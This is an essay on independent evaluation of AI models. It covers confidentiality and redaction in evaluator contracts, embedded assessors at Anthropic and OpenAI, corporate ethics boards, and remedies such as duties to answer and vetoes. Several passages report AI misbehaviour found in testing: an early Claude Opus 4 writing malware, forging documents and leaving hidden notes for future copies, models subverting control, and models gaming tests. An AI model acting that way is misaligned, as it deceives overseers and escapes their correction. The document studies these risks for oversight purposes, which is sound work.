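OpenAI's outside testers sign confidentiality agreements, and OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from the contracts. Testers needed OpenAI's written approval before publishing anything. Confidential information included the outputs of any model still unreleased on the proposed publication date. The contract terms were also confidential, so testers could not tell readers what they had agreed to withhold.

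Under the rule on unreleased models, if a test went so badly that OpenAI shelved the model, the tester would still need permission to publish the results. Readers would therefore hear mostly about models that were good enough to launch.

Companies also read draft reviews, partly to correct mistakes. While METR was preparing its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic revised its report and METR revised its review. These revisions probably improved both documents, but revising this way can also hide the reviewer's first objections. METR avoided this problem in May 2026, when it reviewed part of a risk report that Anthropic had written in February. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the report, so it published one review of the original text and another that anticipated the changes, and recommended the first to readers.

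The May review would also be easy to quote selectively. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR wrote that "we agree with the bottom-line conclusion of the report", but added in the same sentence that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate to establish it. METR agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model, and would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey response as negative. A company could accurately quote only the first half of METR's sentence and leave readers thinking that its reasoning had passed the review.

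Companies often write the summary that most people read. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI said that the system cards it publishes with new models cover assessors' findings "where possible and relevant", which leaves OpenAI to decide what is relevant.

Some redactions matter very little. Lucas Sato of METR listed what METR had removed from its report on OpenAI's GPT-5: details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some background on an interim report. Sato said none of this affected METR's conclusions. Readers can tell such redactions from serious ones only if the evaluator is free to describe what is missing.

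Delay can do as much damage as redaction. A full and honest report on version 4 would have been of little use to the hospitals if it had appeared in July, after the June release. But a short delay makes sense when an evaluator finds a security flaw that the company needs to fix before attackers read about it.

Readers may never hear about an assessment that stopped halfway. In early 2026, METR ran a pilot study of the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* lists a "silent exit option" among the study's terms. With an option like that, a fifth company could join and then leave because it disliked what the evaluators were finding, and readers wouldn't know it had taken part. METR may have needed the option to persuade companies to join.

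Medicine has a partial remedy for missing results. Since 2005, leading medical journals have refused to publish clinical trials unless the researchers registered them before enrolling patients. AI evaluators could similarly announce each assessment at the start and, if it ends early, explain why.

### "Twice as fast"

One finding from 2026 went through several of these steps. Anthropic's public risk report in August acknowledged that AI had sped up the company's research a good deal, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low, though it also considered an overall figure above two plausible. METR had read the private version and calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a figure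 of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. Bot Mutiny reported that METR would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. Lorica (2026) pointed out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models, and that it is unclear how far it applies to more complex work. AP (2026) summarised the finding for general readers, saying Anthropic was developing its systems "around twice as quickly" as a year earlier.

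That summary left out the type of task and the range, which made the finding sound broader and more certain than it was. It also sounded more alarming, so leaving out a caveat does not always help the company.

### The case for confidentiality

In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it does not publish everything relevant to safety because some of it could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training. Its answer is to show this information to evaluators, who then share evidence and reasoned conclusions with the public. For the November assessment, METR quotes a more specific reason: Anthropic wanted to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

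This reason has merit. METR was studying how AI speeds up AI research, and a full account might have helped rivals speed up theirs, which people worried about the pace of AI development would not want. But the same reason could justify withholding almost anything a critic would like to check, and the company with the most to gain from secrecy decides when it applies.

METR was free to state its main conclusions, although most of its best evidence was redacted. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and disclosed that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore have to rely on METR's judgment where experts might disagree.

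### METR at Anthropic, four assessors at OpenAI

Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026 that it had started giving METR staff employee-like access. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that six people received company equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic kept the right to require redactions of certain sensitive findings. Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes. Anthropic gives its other evaluators less access and narrower rights to publish.

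OpenAI announced its agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire a month later, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Two of the assessors published accounts of their terms, Transluce in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Apollo Research in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

| Term | METR at Anthropic | The assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
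| Access | Employee-like use of internal tools | Selected models, records and staff; OpenAI decides whether Transluce gets more |
| Scope | Assessments of the risks from Anthropic's models | An agreed subject for each assessor |
| Publication | METR publishes its results, and Anthropic has no veto | Assessors publish their own findings, but Transluce may not publish results about internal-only models |
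| Redaction and delay | Anthropic can require redactions of some sensitive information | OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |
| Duration | Anthropic promised "ongoing" access | Six weeks for Transluce, four months for Apollo |

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised employee-level access in September, but Transluce wrote that its own access is "not comparable" to an employee's. AI safety researchers complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the programme fell far short of Altman's promise. Mowshowitz (2026) agreed in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, but welcomed the pilot because the assessors were credible and nobody had forced OpenAI to invite them.

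The four assessors have different jobs. Transluce is reviewing OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception. METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward, and sets its own priorities within that run. Apollo is checking four claims about whether models try to subvert human control and whether OpenAI would notice. Goodfire studies the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thought this looked much like contract work. Under the accountants' distinction, Goodfire's work is closer to consulting than to assurance, which readers would not learn from a headline about "four independent assessors".

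The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is probably the most important restriction on Transluce. Its staff will examine at least one such model. If that model deceives its overseers while the released ones behave well, the public report could include only the results about the released models. The complete findings would go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone outside the company's management would know about the deception, but the public would have to trust that committee to act.

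Apollo may publish what it learns in conversation only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently, for example from logs. This would apply if an engineer mentioned that a monitoring system had been switched off for a week. The rule protects OpenAI from an employee's honest mistake, but it also lets the company withhold a true statement. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. OpenAI may not demand a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable.

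These rights are a clear improvement on the 2025 contracts, under which even the terms were confidential. Transluce will report what access it requested and what OpenAI declined. Apollo has already used its freedom to speak, saying in EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. This meant Apollo might be unable to determine whether models can act against users or whether safeguards would detect it. Readers now know before the report appears that an inconclusive result may reflect limited access rather than the models.

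Both arrangements are voluntary. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, written in September before Anthropic had published its terms, Gyges (2026) argued that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. The same is presumably true at OpenAI, which can at least decline to renew a pilot. An open-ended arrangement may be slightly harder to drop, because people would notice if it ended suddenly, whereas a six-week pilot ends on schedule whatever the assessors find.

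### What the evaluators asked for

The AI Evaluator Forum had published its open letter on 18 September, before either company announced its terms. More than 100 people signed at first, and Transluce later put the number above 200. The signatories set five minimum conditions for embedding evaluators:

1. Evaluators are independent, keep full editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest.

2. Companies embed several organisations with different expertise, and let them explain where they disagree with one another and with the company's staff.

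3. Evaluators can publish their methods, findings, access and terms, and can speak directly to the company's board.

4. Companies do not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering findings, and evaluators have funding they can count on.

5. Evaluators get the same access as the senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, apart from sensitive data about customers and other third parties.

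Transluce says its pilot does not meet the fifth condition. The ban on results about internal-only models also seems to conflict with the third, which allows only a time-limited redaction process for specific interests such as security and privacy. Transluce chairs the Forum, so the fact that it accepted weaker terms two months later suggests that evaluators have little bargaining power. It may still have been right to accept, since it hopes for broader access in early 2027 and can tell readers what it lacked.

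Anthropic's arrangement is closer on access. But the conditions might not have prevented the heavy redactions in METR's November assessment, because the AI Evaluator Forum also allows companies to protect "critical interests in intellectual property". "Time-limited" applies to the redaction process, so a company would have to decide quickly what to redact but could keep that evidence secret permanently.

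### Access and evidence

A company can announce that it has given evaluators access before they have found anything. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) states the objection in its title and asks how to make the results of such access useful. In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, Aswad (2026) doubts whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight.

Six people with permission to open any file still have to choose which ones to open and know what to look for. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI platform Hugging Face, made the similar point in EconoTimes that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. If the evaluators cannot publish what they found in the files, outsiders have only the evaluators' opinion.

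Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wants evaluators to publish as much of the underlying evidence as they can, so that readers need to trust them not to lie but need not trust their judgment on hard scientific questions (*Evidence about risk should be transparent*, 2026). Published evidence would also let other companies copy methods that work, let outside scientists take part in setting standards, and expose evaluators who are incompetent or too friendly. Cotra adds that companies' current claims about losing control of AI are too vague for anyone to verify, so an auditor who "confirmed" one would add little.

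METR published its assessment of Anthropic six weeks later. Redactions left it well short of this ideal, but it was still useful to readers who couldn't see the evidence. METR needed access to Anthropic's private report to tell the public that "roughly two" was a better description than "less than two". Another evaluator could give a second opinion by reading the same confidential evidence and publishing whether it agrees. This would fit the Forum's second condition without revealing more of the company's secrets to the public.

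### Does disclosure help?

Evaluators usually disclose conflicts of interest that they cannot remove. An experiment in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) suggests that disclosure can backfire, even though it seems fair to readers, who can then discount the findings.

The participants estimated the value of coins in jars that they saw only briefly and from a distance. They received advice from people who had looked at the jars closely. Participants earned more for accurate guesses. Some advisers also earned more when the guess was accurate, while others earned more when it was too high. One group of participants knew about this conflict of interest, and another did not.

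| Adviser's incentive | Average advice | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate guess | $16.48 | $14.21 |
| High guess, not disclosed | $20.16 | $16.81 |
| High guess, disclosed | $24.16 | $18.14 |

Disclosure led advisers to raise their advice by $4. Estimators became more sceptical, guessing $6.02 below the advice instead of $3.35. But this extra discount of $2.67 was smaller than the increase in the advice, so estimators who knew about the conflict guessed higher than those who did not. Advisers may have exaggerated more because they expected a discount, or because they felt it was acceptable to mislead someone who had been warned.

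Later results are mixed. Huseyn Ismayilov and Jan Potters (2013) found that disclosure neither hurt nor helped (*Disclosing Advisor's Interests Neither Hurts Nor Helps*). In *The Burden of Disclosure*, Sunita Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013) found that people trusted advice less after a disclosure but felt more pressure to follow it, since refusing could look like an accusation. The pressure was weaker when people could decide in private, as readers of an AI report can.

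*Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014) found that when advisers could choose whether to have a conflict of interest, the prospect of disclosing it led many to avoid it. This supports rules such as AEF-1, the Forum's standard on evaluators' independence, even if few people read the disclosures. An evaluator who must publicly disclose any talks with a developer about a job may decide to postpone them.

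None of these experiments involved AI evaluators. Evaluators probably have less freedom to exaggerate than a student advising a stranger about a jar of coins, because they have reputations to protect and other experts can criticise their published reports. But like the stranger, a reader who is told only that the developer paid for a test can't tell how much to discount the result, or even whether it is wrong. A disclosure is more useful if it comes with something readers can check, such as the questions, the scoring rules or a second team's results.

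If an evaluator writes only that "some information has been removed", readers cannot tell whether the redaction matters. It is more useful to say that the estimate for kidney patients depends on 100 questions that the company would not let the laboratory publish.

### What to put in a public report

Evaluators already publish some of what readers need. In METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, for example, METR listed its non-public evidence, which included five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of an earlier report and answers to more than two dozen questions. Suppose the dosing company now hires its laboratory to test version 5. A useful report could contain the following:

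| Part | What the laboratory writes |
|---|---|
| Scope | Version 5, as installed on 12 October; 1,200 typed questions about adult doses; no attempts to trick the assistant |
| Access | The assistant's answers and instructions; the company refused a request for its log of reported errors |
| Criteria | An answer is dangerous if two of three pharmacists think it could seriously injure a patient; the agreed limit is 1% |
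| Result and confidence | Nine dangerous answers (0.75%); the true rate could be from 0.3% to 1.4%, so it may exceed the limit |
| Weak spot | Seven of the nine came from 100 questions about patients with kidney disease, a rate of 7% |
| Disagreements | One pharmacist would have counted four more answers, which would bring the rate to 1.1% |
| Redactions | The company removed the text of the 100 kidney questions; the counts are complete |
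| Not endorsed | The decision to release version 5, its use for kidney patients, and any later version |

The company could summarise this report as follows:

> An outside laboratory ran 1,200 tests on version 5. More than 99% of its answers contained no dangerous error, which is within the agreed safety limit.

Every statement in that summary is true, yet a hospital could read it and install the assistant on a kidney ward. A fair summary needs only a few more sentences:

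> We paid an outside laboratory to test version 5 with 1,200 questions about adult doses. It judged nine answers dangerous, or 0.75%. This is below our limit of 1%, but the true rate may be higher, and one of the three pharmacists thought we had exceeded the limit. For patients with kidney disease, 7% of answers were dangerous, so the assistant should not be used for them. The laboratory did not see our error log or advise us on whether to release version 5.

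The laboratory should write this summary, because it has less reason than the company to leave out bad news. The contract could let the company use the laboratory's name only alongside the full summary and a link to the report. HireVue would have broken such a term when it altered a quotation from its audit. The contract should also let the laboratory publish a correction without asking the company first.

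## Whether outside findings can stop or change a deployment

A company can still release a product after a laboratory publishes a complete and candid report on it. Suppose the dosing company reads that 7% of version 5's answers about kidney patients were dangerous, then installs the assistant on a kidney ward the following week. The company has not broken the contract, which covered what the laboratory could test and publish but included no terms on how the company would respond to the results.

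AI developers generally decide for themselves whether to stop or change a deployment. In the process that the Frontier Model Forum describes, outsiders can confirm a developer's tests or add their own, but the developer judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that leading developers' safety frameworks sometimes did not make clear who had the authority to decide, and sometimes lacked numerical thresholds and genuinely independent audits.

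Advisers who have no power over a decision can still make it look better. Technology companies tried this arrangement with ethics boards before trying it with model evaluators, and two of those boards left a useful public record.

### Google's council

On 26 March 2019, Google announced a council of eight outside advisers on AI, including a philosopher, an economist and a former US deputy secretary of state. In *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI*, Walker (2019), then Google's chief legal officer, promised four meetings that year and a published summary of the discussions. According to MIT Technology Review's *Google appoints an "AI council" to head off controversy* (2019), he said that the council's reports "will help keep us honest", and that it would review projects and plans but could not veto them.

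*What We Lost When We Lost Google ATEAC* (Bryson, 2019), a member's account, says the plan for the first meeting was to spend a whole day looking for weaknesses in Google's unpublished draft policy on face recognition. Members would therefore have seen material that outsiders could not, and Google was asking for their advice while it could still change the policy. But that day was at least a quarter of the time Google expected from members, which implies no more than about four days' work in the year.

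Nearly 2,500 Google employees signed a petition to remove one member of the council, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her views on transgender people and the environment. Google closed the council on 4 April, nine days after announcing it and before it had met.

The public argument was mostly about who sat on Google's council, but some critics thought better members would not have helped much. VentureBeat's *Google's ethics council barely lasted a week* describes the council as looking like an attempt to send signals to consumers and lawmakers. AI Business' *Google's AI Ethics Board Closes After One Week* quotes the Vox journalist Kelsey Piper, who called a seat on the council an "unpaid, toothless position". In a passage reproduced in Boing Boing's *Googler uprising leads to shut down of AI ethics committee* (2019), Piper suggested a modest improvement in which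 the next board would publish specific recommendations and Google would say whether it had followed them and why.

Nobody can know how Google would have treated the council's advice, so the episode is evidence only of how the company designed the council. Axon is a better case for studying what happens to advice.

### Axon's board

Axon makes Tasers and body cameras for police forces. Its AI Ethics Board advised the company for about four years, and the company listened for much of that time. The Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022) credits the board with keeping face recognition out of Axon's products and persuading the company to withdraw a tool that collected data from social media. Members saw products that Axon was still considering, and they could publish their views. They knew their role was advisory, and Axon had already rejected some of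 their advice.

In 2021, Axon told the board about a plan to put Tasers on drones. The board considered it for more than a year, then voted 8–4 in May 2022 against even a small pilot, in which police would have used the drone only where it might spare them from firing a gun. According to the Policing Project (2023), members worried that police forces often fail to enforce their own rules, and that Axon could not properly vet the people who would fly the drones. The board also drew up safeguards in case Axon went ahead, under which Axon would never release a drone with an autonomous weapon and police would need permission from lawmakers to use the Taser drones.

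On 2 June 2022, days after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced that the company would develop armed drones, together with surveillance cameras, to stop mass shootings in schools and other public places. Axon had never asked its ethics board about this use. In The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023), the board's chair, Barry Friedman, recalls begging Smith not to go public without first consulting the board, as its operating principles required. Nine of the 12 members resigned within a week.

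Axon then paused the project, which the board's vote had not made it do. The resignations worked within days, but a board can use that threat only once. Axon replaced the board with a council led by one of its own executives. By September 2023, The Markup could find no public reports from the new council, and the old board's reports had disappeared from Axon's website. Axon still hoped to build robots with less-lethal weapons one day, and had bought a company that makes drones for the military.

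Axon followed the board's advice on face recognition for longer, from 2019 until the Edmonton Police Service's *Police begin Proof of Concept testing of Facial Recognition* (2025) announced a trial on Axon body cameras. In an Associated Press story in the Daily Herald, Friedman objected that Axon was moving ahead without enough public debate, testing or expert scrutiny. Smith replied that the trial was "early-stage field research" and not a product launch. A six-year delay is a substantial result for a board without power, though Axon could end it at any time.

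| | Google's council, 2019 | Axon's board, until 2022 | Axon's new council, from 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What members could see | Google's projects and plans, starting with a draft policy on face recognition | Products in development, including the armed drone | "A limited number of products per year" |
| What they could decide | Nothing; no veto | Nothing, though Axon had agreed to consult them | Nothing; they advise |
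| What the public could read | Google's planned summary of the discussions | The board's own reports and recommendations | No reports by September 2023 |

### Borrowed credibility

Even if a board does excellent work, its reviews can mislead the public when nobody outside knows whether the company took its advice. The company can truthfully describe everything it sells as "reviewed by our independent ethics board" whether or not it acted on the board's objections. Suppose a board reviews 100 products, of which 20 are dangerous, and objects to 15 of the dangerous ones and nine of the sound ones. If the company drops all 24, five of the remaining 76 are dangerous, or 6.6%. If it acts on one objection in three, it drops five dangerous products and three sound ones, and 16.3% of the rest are dangerous. If it ignores the board, 20% are dangerous, the same as with no board.

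If the board publishes its objections, buyers can avoid the 24 products and reduce their risk to 6.6%, whatever the company does. The right to publish can therefore make up for some of the board's lack of power if buyers read the objections and can go elsewhere. It would not protect people who can do neither, such as a child in a school with Axon drones.

The charge of ethics-washing is partly about this borrowed credibility. Thomas Metzinger, a member of the European Commission's expert group, described an example in a 2019 op-ed. By his count, four of the group's 52 members were ethicists. He and a colleague had the job of drafting "red lines", or uses of AI that Europe should rule out, such as lethal autonomous weapons. Members who wanted a more positive document objected. The published guidelines listed "critical concerns" instead, but the Commission could still say that ethicists had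 helped write them.

Ben Wagner worried that companies offer ethics as a substitute for law. A company facing a proposed rule can point to its principles and advisers and argue that it already has the problem under control. Wagner's tests for taking such a process seriously included whether the company explains how it makes decisions and states what happens when its ethical commitments conflict with the law. Google's council would have brought in outside views, but Google had not explained what it would do if the council objected to a project.

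After Google closed the council, MIT Technology Review asked a dozen or so experts what had gone wrong and published their answers in *Hey Google, sorry you lost your ethics council*. Rashida Richardson, of the AI Now Institute, thought the public cannot tell whether a board is a moral compass or "just another rubber stamp" unless companies disclose its responsibilities. Meg Leta Jones, of Georgetown University, wrote that such boards offer infrequent conversations that "at best provide insight and at worst cover". Sam Gregory, of the human rights group Witness, wanted a board with the authority to reject projects.

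In *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* (2020), the legal scholar Elettra Bietti accepts that companies use ethics as a front. But she argues that critics who dismiss all ethics as public relations repeat the companies' mistake of treating moral philosophy as a corporate tool. Philosophers can also ask whether anyone should build a product, or whether companies should regulate themselves.

Axon's board is an example that supports Bietti's point. The board concluded on ethical grounds that police should need lawmakers' permission for armed drones, which is an argument for regulation. One former member, the law professor Ryan Calo, told The Markup that "law needs to be a backstop". Another, Miles Brundage, went on to lead the work on *Frontier AI Auditing*. However, Bietti's defence of ethical inquiry does not answer the complaint that boards like Google's would have had no power.

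Model evaluators can lend credibility without meaning to. People had assumed that METR was claiming to have conducted audits or to provide "meaningful oversight or accountability", so it wrote in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* that it had never intended to claim either.

*Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad*, an essay from inside the campaign group ControlAI, objects that evaluations move the burden of proof away from AI companies. A short or clumsy test helps a company that may release a model unless an evaluator finds a danger, but it would leave the company without the evidence it needs if it had to prove safety first, as the maker of a new drug does. The objection is a good one, but it applies more to treating the absence of a finding as permission than to testing itself. ControlAI itself cites test results, including Anthropic's experiments on blackmail by AI models.

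### What companies did about 179 findings

The fullest evidence on how companies treat evaluators' findings is the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published on 18 November 2026. Stephen Casper and three co-authors collected 449 reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations, dating from March 2023 to August 2026. They then narrowed down the findings:

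| Stage | Findings | What the researchers counted |
|---|---|---|
| All findings | 1,120 | Each distinct finding about a frontier model |
| Trackable findings | 211 | Adverse test results about an identifiable model or developer, on something that could be a credible hazard under developers' own safety frameworks |
| Significant risks | 179 | Findings that met criteria for significant risk, which the researchers had set beforehand |
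| No adequate public response | 154 | 86% of the significant risks |

The first screening excluded four in five findings. A reassuring test result would not count, nor would a general complaint about the industry. Using developers' own frameworks is a strength because a company cannot easily claim that it never recognised the hazard.

A finding counted as having a response only if the company made a specific change in proportion to the risk, such as altering the model, adding a safeguard or restricting access. The company also had to document the change publicly and explicitly link it to the finding. Only 25 of the 179 findings met this strict test.

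Companies may still have acted in the other 154 cases. Suppose the dosing company reads about the kidney errors in March, corrects the assistant in April, and writes in its release notes that it has "improved dosing accuracy". Patients are safer, but the researchers would have recorded no response because the notes do not mention the laboratory. A company may also keep quiet about a security fix so that attackers do not learn of the weakness, or withdraw the model for other reasons. Companies had less than four months to respond to the latest findings before the study came out.

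Companies dealt with 57% of the significant risks if they quietly fixed half of the 154, but only 14% if they fixed none. The study cannot distinguish between these cases, and neither can a hospital or regulator that relies on public documents.

Public reports also omit some of what evaluators find. Contracts forbid publishing some findings, which may include the worst ones. Other findings may go unreported because the company fixed the problem while the evaluator was still writing. It is therefore unclear whether the full record would look better or worse than the public one. Careful people could also disagree about whether a company's response, such as a new filter, was proportionate.

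Governments did little more than the companies. The researchers found that policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 trackable findings, or 19%, and only one case involved binding action. A speech or consultation paper that draws on a test may influence a later law, but it does not require anyone to fix a model.

Casper also helped write *Frontier AI Auditing*, and the Belfer Center study recommends formal duties for companies, so its findings support a policy he already favoured. But a company that thinks the 86% figure is unfair can easily reduce it by publishing a list of the findings it acted on and what it changed.

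### Apollo's advice on Claude Opus 4

Anthropic changed Claude Opus 4 before releasing it, and its May 2025 system card for the model included Apollo Research's advice against deploying an early version. Anthropic had given Apollo that version, and Apollo put it in simulated situations where deception would help it reach a goal. The model tried to write self-spreading malware, forged legal documents and left hidden notes for future copies of itself. Apollo thought these efforts would probably have failed in practice, but it still advised "against deploying this model either internally or externally".

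Anthropic attributed most of this to a flaw in the early version, which was far too willing to follow harmful instructions from whoever had set it up. This was partly because Anthropic had accidentally left out, for most of the training, some data meant to discourage such behaviour. Anthropic also argued that Apollo's scenarios were extreme, since most included an instruction to pursue the goal at any cost and none included an instruction to avoid deception. Anthropic trained the model further, tested it, and released it on 22 May.

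Anthropic acknowledges in the system card that it had not repeated Apollo's tests on later versions. It was confident, based on its own tests with similar prompts, that the final model did not raise the same level of concern. Anthropic may well have been right, but Apollo, the only organisation that had advised against deployment, had not checked whether its objection still applied.

It is also unclear how much difference Apollo made. Anthropic said it had not yet fixed the fault when Apollo ran its tests, so it might have made the same repairs without the warning. Someone using the Belfer Center criteria would have to decide whether Anthropic had linked the repairs closely enough to Apollo's finding. Still, Anthropic published the advice in Apollo's own words, along with its reasons for going ahead, whereas Axon announced its drones before its board could finish a report.

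Apollo could not have stopped the release if Anthropic had disagreed. Anthropic decided what had gone wrong, whether it had fixed the fault, and whether its own tests were enough. Under a stricter arrangement, someone else would make at least one of those decisions.

### From an answer to a veto

The Belfer Center researchers compared AI evaluators with oversight bodies in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and concluded that AI lacks formal procedures for responding to a finding, repairing the fault and checking the repair. Possible remedies range from a duty to reply to a power to block release. In the dosing case, they might work like this:

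| Remedy | What it would require | How the company could still avoid a real repair |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to answer | Within 30 days, the company publishes what it will do about the kidney errors, or why it will do nothing | By giving a weak reason |
| Deadline for repair | The company corrects the errors within 60 days or takes the assistant off kidney wards | By making a quick change that hides the errors |
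| Repeat test | The laboratory puts new kidney questions to the corrected version | By training the assistant on the kind of question it expects |
| Escalation | The laboratory takes an unresolved finding to the company's board, then to a regulator | By persuading the board that the launch matters more |
| Power to block | Nobody may use version 5 until a regulator agrees | By calling the release a minor update that needs no approval |

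A duty to answer is the least demanding of these. It leaves the decision with the company but puts the reasons on record, where a customer, a journalist or a judge can examine them later. It would also have settled most of the uncertainty in the Belfer study, because a company that had quietly repaired a model would have had to say so. The duty should cover each finding separately, because readers cannot tell from a general reply, like Facebook's to its civil rights auditors, which proposals the company has rejected.

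A company cannot respond to a finding it never receives. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) explains that many researchers who find flaws in AI systems do not report them, partly because they lack legal protection, and that others tell only one developer when several have the same problem. If the wrong kidney doses came from a model that five medical products share, for example, the laboratory's client might correct its own product while the other four stayed dangerous. The paper proposes a standard report form, legal protection for researchers who act in good faith, and a coordination centre that would send each report to every affected developer.

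Deadlines work best when missing one has a consequence. Many software security researchers impose one without any law. They tell a company about a flaw, wait for a fixed period, often 90 days, and then publish the flaw whether or not the company has fixed it. An AI evaluator could do the same only if its contract left it free to publish.

A repeat test has to be large enough to show that the repair worked. If the laboratory asks 40 new kidney questions, as many as in its first test, and finds no dangerous answers, the true rate of dangerous answers could still be as high as about 7%, by the usual 95% standard. To be equally sure the rate is below 1%, the laboratory would need about 300 questions with no dangerous answers. The company should also have to change something before each new attempt. Otherwise, a flawed system will eventually pass by luck, just as it would if the company took it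 to one laboratory after another.

### A heartburn drug

An example from drug regulation combines several of these remedies. In September 2019, Valisure, an online pharmacy that tested the medicines it sold, petitioned the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to recall ranitidine, a heartburn drug best known as Zantac. It had measured more than three million nanograms of NDMA, a probable cause of cancer, in a single tablet, when the acceptable daily intake was 96 nanograms.

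Valisure had no power over the manufacturers. But FDA rules require the agency to respond to such a petition within 180 days, even if only to say that it needs more time, and the FDA has its own laboratories. Its scientists found that heating the samples, as Valisure's method did, itself produced NDMA. They found far less with a cooler method.

The FDA kept testing ranitidine, and outside laboratories warned that NDMA could build up in the drug over time. The FDA confirmed that NDMA levels rose even in normal storage and rose much more at higher temperatures. On 1 April 2020, it asked manufacturers to withdraw all ranitidine from the American market and credited outside laboratories with prompting the new tests.

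The pharmacy was right that the drug had a problem, though it was badly wrong about the amount. Acting on its figure at once would have meant relying on a faulty test, but rejecting the petition because of that fault would have left the drug on sale. The repeat tests therefore mattered as much as the regulator's power to act. That power was limited, since the FDA generally cannot order drug companies to recall a product. But it can go to court to seize unsafe drugs, so manufacturers have good reason to agree when it asks for a recall.

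The process took nearly seven months. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) reports that major AI models come out roughly every 110 days. At that pace, a developer would release one new model, and almost a second, before the regulator had finished with the original model. A similar process for AI would need much shorter deadlines, or rules that carry an unresolved finding over to the next model until someone shows that it no longer applies.

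### Taking a finding to the board

A company's board can stop a release, but it may not have heard about an outside evaluator's finding. Managers who want to launch have a reason to describe the evaluator's objections as minor. Gomez and colleagues propose that AI developers set up internal audit departments, as listed companies and banks commonly do. Internal auditors work for the company but report directly to the board. They could examine the "release gates" (the checks a model has to pass before launch) and the rules on who may override them.

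An internal auditor could keep a list of outside findings, recording who is responsible for each one, the deadline for acting, and the evidence that the repair worked. A board that saw this list every month could at least ask why a recommendation had not been carried out, a problem that was common in the field scan of AI auditors. Gomez and colleagues expect audits of decision-making to cost less and cause less delay than tests of the models. The results of these audits should also stay valid longer, because a company's lines of authority change less often than its software.

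The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already requires companies that sign it to assess how well they manage the most serious risks and to report the results to the board or an equivalent body, but it lets them choose who does the assessing. Gomez and colleagues note that independence may be hard to preserve in fast-moving companies still run by their founders. At Axon, the chief executive who overruled the ethics board had also founded the company. Escalation to the board of directors would not have helped much if the founder dominated it.

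### Who could say no to a model

Escalation to a regulator solves that problem if the regulator can act. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, reports that leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body that would test advanced models before deployment. The talks followed a July essay by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposing a body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that polices American stockbrokers. The authority can fine or expel brokers, and expulsion is a serious threat because the law requires most of them to belong. Without a similar law, an AI body could test a model and object to it, but the developer could leave and release the model anyway.

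A veto also has drawbacks that a duty to answer does not. In the earlier example, a board with a veto would have blocked 15 dangerous products and nine sound ones, so more than a third of its vetoes would have been mistakes. The veto would still do more good than harm if releasing a dangerous product were more than 60% as bad as blocking a sound one. That condition probably holds for a dosing assistant. It is less certain for a model that finds security flaws in hospital computers, where a delay could leave the flaws open to attackers.

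The tests may not yet be good enough to support a veto over the most serious risks. Cotra points out that no settled way exists to measure whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control, and that a model may score well on existing tests only because it learned to game them during training. A regulator relying on such tests could block a safe model or, more worryingly, pass a dangerous one. The company could then say that the regulator had its chance to object, and its managers might feel less responsible for a decision that someone else could have stopped.

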